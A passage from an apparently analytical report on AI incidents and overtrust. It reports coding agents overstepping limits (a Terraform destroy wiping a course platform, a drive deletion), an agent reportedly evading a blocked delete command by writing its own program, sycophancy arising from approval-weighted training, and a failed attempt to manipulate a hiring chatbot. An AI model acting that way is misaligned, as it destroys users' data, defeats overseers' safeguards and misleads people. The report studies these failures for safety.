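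On 26 February 2026 he began the work on a new laptop and forgot that the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build it again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it had started creating them before he could react. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates.

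Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new laptop in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice the replacement. Terraform's list of what it managed now included the real course platform. The agent then proposed to run "terraform destroy", which removes everything on the list, because that would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead.

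The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automatic backups were tied to the database, so they disappeared too. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, adding about 10 percent to his bill. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

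Grigorev says the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all. His explanation is more useful than the root cause Fortune (2026) gave, "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". That mistake started this accident, but the next one will probably start with a different mistake.

His case also shows the weakness of confirmation steps. Nobody at PocketOS had a chance to object, so asking a person "are you sure?" might have been enough there. At DataTalks.Club, a person who teaches Terraform saw the destructive command and accepted it because he was wrong about what it would destroy. A useful confirmation would have named the production database. Deletion protection, an AWS setting that blocks deletion of a database until somebody turns it off, would probably have worked better still.

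In both cases the data survived because the hosting company held a copy that the customer didn't know about. Atherton groups the two deletions with five other failures of agents and workflow software recorded in the same three months. In one of these, a Google agent reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files. Seven cases are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

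### McHire and the password 123456

Ordinary neglect can expose an AI product even when the AI does nothing wrong. McHire is a recruitment site that 90 percent of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and the shifts they want. On 30 June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry told both companies that they had got in, as they describe in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

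They had found a login page for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for one of its test jobs and saw that their application was numbered about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the system returned a real applicant's details. It evidently didn't check whether an account was allowed to see the record requested. Engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, the "IDOR" in the title.

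Carroll and Curry say that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, but Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that the records were chats, "NOT job applications", and that most of them contained no personal information. If that is right, fewer than 32 million contained any. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which held names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Paradox says that nobody else had used the account, which had been idle since 2019. ISACA's summary, that a hiring system "leaked applications", suggests much more than anyone has shown. On the public evidence, this was close to a near miss, because two well-meaning people found the enormous exposure before anyone else did.

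The AI Incident Database lists McHire as Incident 1179, and its *Report 6121* attributes the exposure to the default login and the flaw in the internal API. Both were weaknesses in the system that stored the chatbot's conversations and had nothing to do with machine learning. A plain web form on the same servers would have exposed the same details. Carroll and Curry also tried to manipulate the chatbot, Olivia, but failed, apparently because it was restricted to a list of prepared responses.

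McHire still belongs with the agent cases because its main fault was excessive permission. An account for one imaginary restaurant could open the records of applicants to real ones, much as a token meant for managing web addresses could delete PocketOS's database. A strong password would have kept these two researchers out, but it would not have stopped someone with a legitimate account, such as a restaurant owner, from trying other numbers.

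Paradox took responsibility and disabled the login in less than two hours. It admitted that the account should have been closed long before and that its penetration tests (attempted break-ins by specialists) had missed the flaw. It also said that no other client was affected, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported further weak-password problems at the company. McDonald's, as the deployer, could have asked for a list of accounts with access to its applicants' data, where an account unused for six years would have stood out.

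### Whether limits remove the savings

Businesses automate so that people don't have to do or check every step, and each new limit seems to return some of that work to them. Automation saves considerable work. Eight months after the trouble with Sam, Truell said that AI handles 80 percent of support tickets from Cursor's own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Grigorev told Rootly that he didn't want to go back to working by hand. Railway made deletions instant because customers' automated scripts relied on commands taking effect immediately.

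The objection is right about some limits and wrong about others, because their costs differ so much.

| Limit | Cases it would probably have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold replies that state a rule missing from the written terms | Air Canada, Cursor | Staff time for the replies held back |
| Give each token or account only the access it needs | PocketOS, McHire | Time to set up and maintain |
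| Wait 48 hours before deleting data for good | PocketOS, DataTalks.Club | Two more days of storage |
| Keep backups where the agent can't delete them | PocketOS, DataTalks.Club | Storage and regular tests |
| Have a person run every destructive command | PocketOS, perhaps DataTalks.Club | Slower work, and the person must understand the command |

The delay and the separate backups barely reduce the savings, because the agent works just as fast as before. The same is mostly true of narrow permissions once somebody has set them up. Grigorev now has a script that restores the latest backup every night, checks that the copy works and then switches it off, so he pays only for storage.

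Customer service is harder, because checking a reply takes a person's time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company gets 10,000 support emails a month and pays $5 to have a person answer each one. Automating every reply would save $50,000 a month, before the cost of the software. If a tenth of the automated replies stated a rule the company couldn't match to its terms, and staff answered those emails instead, the company would still save $45,000. A company whose customers ask almost entirely about refunds would save much less.

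A company could also reasonably decide to accept occasional mistakes, provided it honours the wrong promises that result. C$812 is a trivial sum for an airline, and honouring a few wrong promises may well cost less than reviewing thousands of correct ones. But Air Canada contested a claim for C$880, and nobody knows how many other customers saw the same answer and gave up. Companies should also tolerate fewer mistakes when money can't repair them, as with a deleted database that has no other copy.

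The objection is most convincing against requiring human approval for everything an agent does. Grigorev's first response was to take away all of Claude Code's permissions in Terraform and run every command himself, which gave up part of what he wanted from an agent. Blocking particular commands gives up less but is less reliable. He described a social media post in which a coding agent, blocked from using a delete command, wrote a small program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates why he would rather keep an agent away from production than list the things it mustn't do there.

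He doesn't follow this advice completely. He says separate AWS accounts for testing and production would have made the accident technically impossible, and that he would insist on them if he had a team for each service. But he works alone and didn't think a second account was worth the trouble, so he kept everything in one. He did put the new website in its own Terraform project and turn on deletion protection.

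## Overtrust: relying on AI output more than it deserves

Overtrust means relying on an AI system more than its reliability at the task justifies. Human review of the system's work is a useful control only if the reviewer rejects bad output. Alexey Grigorev saw the command that would delete his course platform, thought it made sense and let the coding agent run it.

### How many errors a reviewer lets through

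Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reviewer accepts 95 of them. If the reviewer can't tell which outputs are wrong, they will on average reject four right ones and one wrong one, and accept the other 19 errors.

This assumes that every output is plainly right or wrong, that nobody checks the work afterwards, and that the reviewer rejects at random. The last assumption is pessimistic, because most reviewers know something about their subject. But even a reviewer who rejected only five outputs, all of them wrong, would let 15 of the 20 errors through. In general, if a share *e* of the outputs is wrong and the reviewer rejects a smaller share *r*, at least 1 − *r*/*e* of the errors get through. Here that is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75 percent.

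Reliance exceeds reliability by 15 percentage points in this example, but a reviewer could close that gap without being able to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Rejecting 20 outputs at random would close it, yet on average would still pass 16 errors and discard 16 good outputs. It is more informative to measure separately how often people accept wrong output and how often they reject right output.

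Accepting every output can be sensible. If a reviewer working alone would be right only 60 percent of the time, and can't tell which of the system's outputs are wrong, overruling the system will usually make things worse. That reviewer isn't overtrusting the system, but the employer shouldn't count the review as a safeguard.

### Automation bias, anchoring and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that follow from it: people act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

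Overtrust can greatly reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

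Anchoring is a subtler form of overtrust, in which the AI's answer shifts a person's own estimate towards it. A doctor who would have said a patient's risk was 10 percent might say 30 percent after seeing software put it at 40. A count of accepted outputs would miss this influence, because the doctor didn't accept the software's answer.

Complacency is a failure of attention. Hoffmann describes it in drivers of partly automated cars, who have to watch a system that usually needs no help. People are bad at doing this for long periods. Crash investigators found many cases in which the car handed back control less than one second before impact. Nobody can take over properly in that time, but a driver who had been watching the road might have braked earlier.

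People can also rely on a wrong answer without any of these failings, because it is the official answer and they have no reason to doubt it. Jake Moffatt relied on a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, although the correct rule was on a linked page. The chatbot's answer was specific and came from the company that made the rule, and customers use a chatbot largely to avoid reading the policy themselves. The tribunal therefore seems right to have found his reliance reasonable.

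It is unclear whether people are less careful with a company's own chatbot than with, say, a search engine. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found few direct studies of such chatbots in real settings.

### Britain's voice-recognition check of English tests

Overtrust is harder to excuse in professionals whose job includes checking. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama showed organised cheating in English tests that foreign students took to get British visas, with fluent stand-ins taking the speaking test for the candidates. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, then used voice recognition software to find voices that appeared under several names in its recordings.

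Hoffmann writes that the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings and that human reviewers then declared more than half of them invalid, probably because of automation bias and anchoring. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives a different sequence:

1. The software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88 percent. Most of the tests had taken place in the UK.
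2. Two trained listeners independently checked each flagged test. They confirmed 58 percent of the matches and rejected the other 42 percent because there was some doubt.
3. ETS adjusted the results using the overall pattern at each test centre.
4. For the UK, it ended up with 58 percent of tests "invalid" and 39 percent "questionable". These add up to the 97 percent.

A test could be "questionable" because many others at the same centre were invalid, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

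So the listeners did not simply approve the software's matches. They may have accepted many false ones, but nobody can say how many, because ETS had never used the software on this test and ran no pilot or control group. The listeners may also have been anchored, since they were judging matches the software had already made.

The overtrust is clearer at the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration. For two years it revoked the visas of people with invalid results without getting expert advice on the voice evidence. Five officials visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. The National Audit Office found no evidence that the ministry had actively looked for innocent people among the accused.

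The Home Office had warning signs it could have followed up. In 100 of the "invalid" speaking tests, the score was below the level required for study in the UK, and it would be odd to hire a stand-in who speaks poor English. The Home Office suggested that some visas needed only a low score. One student told the auditors that he had taken his test in London, but the Home Office's letter to him listed the location as Leicester. His bank records showed he was in London that day. He was told that this proved nothing, because he could still have used a stand-in. That was possible, but the wrong location was also a reason to check whether the recording was his.

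Two experts later estimated how many people ETS had wrongly accused. The first, working for the National Union of Students in 2015, suggested up to 2,000. He assumed that the software was wrong in up to 20 percent of cases and the listeners in up to 30 percent. Multiplied together, these rates give 6 percent, or about 2,000 of the 33,663 invalid UK tests. The Home Office's expert started from a 2 percent error rate in a pilot on a different test and concluded that the listeners would have brought it well below 1 percent. Both estimates assume that the listeners caught most of the software's mistakes. If they tended to repeat those mistakes, as anchoring would lead them to do, both estimates are too low.

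However, many people did cheat. About 92 percent of the invalid speaking tests had the marks of a fluent speaker, and courts convicted 25 people involved in organised fraud. The ETS results were good evidence that many people in a large group had cheated, but the Home Office treated them as proof of each person's guilt. At a court hearing in January 2017, its representatives conceded that the ETS finding alone could not prove that a particular person had cheated.

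By March 2019 about 2,500 people who had taken the tests had been forced to leave the country and some 7,200 had left voluntarily, though not all because of the tests. People with suspect results had won more than 3,600 appeals. Most of those appeals were on human rights grounds, so the total doesn't show how many matches were false. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17 percent of them the person proved their innocence, and in another 57 percent the cheating was not proven.

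### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules worked as intended. The government paid A$440,000 for the report, according to Newsday (2025). The 237-page document, published in July 2025, contained references to research that doesn't exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. It cited one nonexistent book on five pages. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to the errors.

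Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it had agreed to Deloitte using AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and it confirmed that this had "likely contributed" to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte staff had not disclosed this when they first apologised. It asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the fee.

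Fortune (2025) reported that the revised version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system. But Deloitte wrote in its letter that the new disclosure records the agreed work on computer code, so a reader of the corrected report may not learn how the references went wrong.

This is a clearer case of overtrust than the English tests, because looking up a reference takes only a minute or two and the client was paying for assurance. It is unclear from the letters whether somebody read the citations and believed them or nobody looked. The description of the task may have contributed, since few people expect a tool that formats footnotes to make up a book. But "completing" a citation means supplying missing facts, and a language model can be quite unreliable at that even if it formats citations reliably.

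Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings, but Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. If the findings stand without them, it is unclear what purpose they served in the report.

### What experiments have found

Incident reports rarely record how often people accept wrong output. Experiments can measure this, because the researchers decide which outputs will be wrong.

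Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the assistant followed its correct answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 percent. A reviewer with those rates would accept about 16 of the 20 errors in the earlier example and reject about six of the 80 correct outputs.

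Shaw and Nave found that faulty AI advice lowered people's accuracy regardless of time pressure and incentives, although both affected how well people did overall. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the faulty advice. Puzzles like the ones in this study probably exaggerate the effect, since some participants would have reached the same wrong answer without AI, and a mistake had far less serious consequences for them than it would for a doctor or an immigration official.

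Two trials tested doctors on more realistic work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7).

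The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, but the design mixes two effects. The group with planted errors received bad advice on three cases and also missed the good advice that the other group received. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial suggests that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to automation bias, but it included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped.

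*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. Again there were six cases, with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light that the researchers derived from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. Because they got both kinds of information together, it is impossible to tell which one helped.

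### Warnings, explanations and AI literacy

The traffic light fits a wider pattern in the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. General warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Citing sources also tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes answers easier to check.

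Interventions that make people think before they accept an answer also reduce overreliance, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), but users rate them less favourably. A company that judges its product by customer satisfaction might well remove them even though they work.

Hoffmann warns that two popular remedies, explanations and AI literacy, can backfire. For explanations, Hoffmann cites *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (2022), a review of 37 papers on AI systems that explain their output. The review supports the warning, finding that explanations can reduce some biases and worsen others.

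The evidence on literacy is much weaker. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Sometimes they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model, and a third of these were wrong. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who were "extremely familiar". Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning also made slightly less accurate choices.

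Hoffmann describes this as an association between high AI literacy and an excessive distrust that led to lower accuracy. But Jacobs and colleagues measured self-reported familiarity, not knowledge, and they didn't train anybody. The correlation with accuracy was −0.188, so familiarity accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), by contrast, mentions recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI when they also get literacy training.

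The antidepressant experiment also shows that people can rely on a system too much and too little at the same time. On a scale from 0 to 1, wrong advice lowered the clinicians' average score from 0.36 to 0.30. But someone who had followed every recommendation, including the wrong ones, would have scored 0.67. Making these clinicians more suspicious of the software could have protected them from its errors but still left their patients with worse prescriptions.

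Wrong advice with an explanation based on the patient's medical history produced the lowest score, 0.26, significantly worse than no advice. Wrong advice without an explanation scored 0.30, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily. This explanation therefore didn't protect people from wrong advice, but the evidence that it made them do worse is weaker.

### Whether "overtrust" blames the wrong people

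Calling a failure "user overtrust" makes it sound like the user's fault. It hides the role of the companies that designed and advertised the system and the authorities that required people to use it. This objection is serious because those organisations often write the first account of what went wrong.

NarxCare, the opioid risk score, supports the objection. Its maker stresses that the score should inform doctors' decisions, not replace them. But according to Hoffmann, many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can search its data without a warrant. A doctor who overrules a high score and turns out to be wrong has left a record that a prosecutor can find, and so runs a much greater risk than one who follows the score and leaves a patient in pain. Hoffmann reports that prescriptions have fallen even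 for people who need them, but this account relies largely on a 2021 magazine article and can't show how often that happens.

If the doctors act as though the score is more reliable than it is, they are relying on it too much, even if they doubt it. Training them to be sceptical would do little good, since many may be sceptical already. Legal protection for doctors who record their reasons for overruling the score would probably help more.

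The objection also applies to driver assistance. Investigators found that manufacturers' design choices contributed to drivers' complacency, so blaming a crash only on an inattentive driver would leave those designs unchanged.

But users are sometimes responsible for relying on AI too much. No law required Deloitte to use AI for its footnotes. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, treating this as a failure of professional checking and not as an excusable fault in the tool.

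A fair test is whether the person had a reason to doubt the output, a practical way to check it, and the freedom to act on what they found.

| Who relied on the output | Reason to doubt it | Practical way to check | Free to overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Very little | Yes, the linked page | Yes |
| Home Office | Yes, untested software and odd results | Yes, an independent expert | Yes |
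| Deloitte | Yes, if staff knew that AI invents references | Yes, looking them up | Yes |
| Doctors using NarxCare | Yes, the score is only a guide | Partly, by examining the patient | Only at some legal risk |

By this test, the Home Office and Deloitte deserve most of the blame for their own reliance, while Moffatt and the doctors deserve little. Others can still share responsibility. ETS bears some for assuring the Home Office that the software was suitable, even though the officials should have asked for proof.

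The test also matters for employers who rely on human reviewers to oversee an AI system. The doctors in Pakistan had training and other references, and they didn't have to use ChatGPT, but the group with planted errors still did worse. An employer who gives reviewers less time and training than those doctors had has good reason to expect them to miss errors, and can't put all the blame on them when they do.

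## Product design: agreement, attachment and long conversations

In the experiments on overtrust, researchers chose which of the AI's answers would be wrong, but in ordinary use a chatbot's mistakes may tend to match what the user already believes. People are unlikely to catch a mistake they agree with. The developer's decisions partly determine how strong this tendency is.

Poor product design, unlike a defect, makes foreseeable harm more likely even when a system works as its developer intended. It also differs from a missing control. Suppose a companion app sends its users messages saying that it misses them. If the messages keep lonely people chatting late into the night, they are poor design. If a fault in the app's clock sends one at 3 a.m., that is a defect. If a user replies that she wants to die and the app has no way to connect her with a person, a control is missing.

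A design is poor only if the developer could reasonably have built a better one. A chatbot that never comforted anyone would foster less attachment, but it might be useless to someone who is grieving. The most informative studies therefore compare one design with another.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can arise from how developers train chatbots, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The company first trains a model on examples of good responses. The model then writes responses to many prompts, "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights affect how the model responds.

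Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, and training will push the model towards flattery even though nobody at the company wanted it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators".

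### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believes the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

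The updated model did more than pay compliments. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before release, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's ongoing research on emotional reliance on chatbots was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

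The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard against this problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, which the new signal also rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore tend to do well in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

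The episode involved all three kinds of failure. The flattery was a defect because OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it. The extra weight on user approval was a design choice, and the lack of a sycophancy test was a missing control. This analysis relies on OpenAI's own account, and the company called its explanation of the training an early assessment.

The rollback returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API in March 2026. That month, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used it for about half of the conversations in their experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

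### How sycophantic newer models are

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with different standing instructions. In one test, they counted how often the model sided with an opinion the user had stated. In another, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions.

| Instructions to the model | Sided with the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
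|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None added | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The opinion scores are hard to interpret, because a model might agree with a user for good reasons. The accuracy scores are clearer. New instructions alone raised the same model's accuracy by 22 percentage points, so it could do better than it did by default.

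Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. That is mildly reassuring, though the problem had not gone away. GPT-5.4-mini is much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and comparable scores for those models are hard to find.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

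The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more encouraging. They gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes first. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers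 usually call a small effect. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser, and even a flatterer can mention something the user had overlooked. When they made their chatbot more sycophantic, it did less to bring people together but still didn't drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues instead compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of their effect may come from the disapproving chatbot.

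Both studies therefore suggest that extra flattery makes advice worse. Whether flattering advice is worse than no advice probably depends on the subject. Someone deciding how to split three dollars with a stranger has little to defend, but someone describing a quarrel has usually told the chatbot only one side.

### Warmth, personas and memory

Developers often give a chatbot a warm persona, such as a patient friend or a romantic partner. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested how such warmth affects accuracy by training five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points. Training two of the models to be colder did not cause a similar rise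 in errors.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to how people judged a conflict. But they varied the tone separately from the advice, whereas training for warmth changed the content of the answers.

A persona can also foster attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of one model to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The strongly relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion and acted invested in the user. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

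In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment grew, however. People who used these versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and their sadness increased faster over the month. The relationship-seeking versions still had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

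The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. This statistical pattern resembles dependence but is not a diagnosis. Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level.

Memory might deepen attachment too, because a chatbot that brings up last week's hospital visit can seem to care. It also gives a sycophantic model more to agree with. OpenAI says memory has worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference, although participants clearly noticed it. Relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised even without memory, which suggests that a chatbot's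 manner matters more than what it remembers.

Engagement prompts, such as a question at the end of every reply or a notification that invites the user back, could do harm by prolonging conversations that a tired or distressed person would otherwise end. Kirk and colleagues didn't test these prompts separately, so this is a plausible guess.

### Loneliness and dependence

It is harder to show that chatbots make people lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day. The heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants decided how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed people overall.

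In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot and a control group played word games, for at least ten minutes on most days over 21 days. The study found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships.

Three weeks may be too short for such effects to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensely for social purposes spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. The link between chatbot use and wellbeing through in-person contact was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. The second survey measured chatbot use, social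 contact and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't establish which came first.

Taking AI away from people who already use it gives better evidence of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased in-person contact. It had no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

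Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues for help instead. This is evidence against blaming loneliness entirely on humanlike design, because a plain, useful assistant can also replace a conversation with a colleague.

Sycophantic chatbots may also make people less satisfied with their real social interactions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people.

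These average effects are small or absent, but averages are poor evidence about rare, severe harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would have about an 82 percent chance of including no such case. Researchers also monitor participants and limit their conversations, which makes severe harm less likely in a trial than at home.

### Safeguards that check one message at a time

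Many safeguards check each message for dangerous content, such as instructions for self-harm. Jiao and colleagues discuss a teenager who died after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. They point out that a relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5 percent chance that his neighbours are spying on him, and each supportive reply from a chatbot leads him to multiply the odds by 1.2. After one reply he puts the chance at about 6 percent, a change that hardly seems worth flagging. After 20 replies he puts it at 67 percent. He mistakenly treats every reply as new evidence, when the chatbot is only repeating his own suspicion.

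*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies this process in simulations. Its simulated users revise their beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, and some still become convinced of something false. Warning them that the chatbot may be sycophantic makes this much rarer but doesn't prevent it. Warned users quickly learn to distrust a chatbot that flatters them constantly, so a moderately sycophantic one may be more dangerous to them. The simulations can't show how often this happens to real people, who reason less consistently.

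Checking each reply for factual errors would not solve the problem either, because a chatbot could mislead a user by leaving out evidence even if everything it wrote were true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that sycophancy can make people very sure of a poorly supported belief by distorting which evidence they see. In its experiment, ordinary chatbots behaved like ones explicitly instructed to supply confirming evidence.

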